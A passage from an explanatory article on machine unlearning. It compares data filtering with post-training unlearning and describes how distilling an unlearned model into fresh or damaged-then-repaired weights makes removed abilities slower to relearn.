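The unlearned model started with by far the worst predictions on medical text, yet it caught up first. A model's initial performance can therefore be misleading about how much it has lost. Removing documents was only slightly better than unlearning here, but more than ten times better than post-training methods in *Deep Ignorance*. The two studies used different subjects, filters and definitions of recovery, so the sizes of these advantages aren't comparable, but how well removing data works evidently depends on how good the filter is.

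Probes identified medical tokens in the filtered models almost as well as in the unfiltered one, and the gap shrank as the models grew. But the probes struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that the filtered models distinguish tokens they have learned to predict from tokens they haven't. A probe can therefore detect a subject even when the model has learned very little about it. The same could apply to a probe for harmful requests.

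### Distilling into fresh weights

The strongest evidence for removal after training comes from Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and a control model of the same design on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the control's outputs in both languages until the two models behaved almost identically.

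The formerly bilingual model and the control produced nearly the same outputs, but when both were later trained on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. Their weights held different things, so their behaviour alone could not have shown which model had lost Korean. A randomly initialised network trained to imitate the control learned Korean about as slowly as the control did.

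This suggested a way to remove abilities for which no control exists. The researchers applied an ordinary unlearning method and then distilled the unlearned network, which means training a fresh network to reproduce its outputs. The fresh network learned the wanted abilities and was much slower to relearn the unwanted one, in some cases coming close to the control. The results depended on how well the original unlearning had worked, and were weaker for RMU on arithmetic.

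Training a fresh network is expensive, so Lee, Foote and colleagues also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. They set the starting weights to

(1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random weights

Setting α to 0.6 and β to 0.1 shrinks every weight to 40 per cent of its value and adds a little noise. Distillation then restores the wanted behaviour. Heavier damage to the weights made the model slower to relearn the unwanted behaviour. At the strongest setting, the model resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 per cent of the compute. The method also helped on a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, but it came closest to matching a control in small models and on simple divisions, such as English and Korean.

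Slow relearning is convincing evidence of removal here because it is measured against a control and the method does not train for slowness. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes using the delay as a formal measure of forgetting and also maximising it. Maximising the delay might make a model harder to train without removing anything, and the delay would then no longer distinguish removal from masking.

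Distillation and damage probably remove concepts for a reason similar to the one behind clean-up in grokking, where weight decay shrank whatever no longer helped. In each case, the network keeps or rebuilds only what its current training rewards. Ordinary fine-tuning puts little pressure on the network to discard a concept, because it starts from weights that already hold the concept and can stop once the outputs look right.
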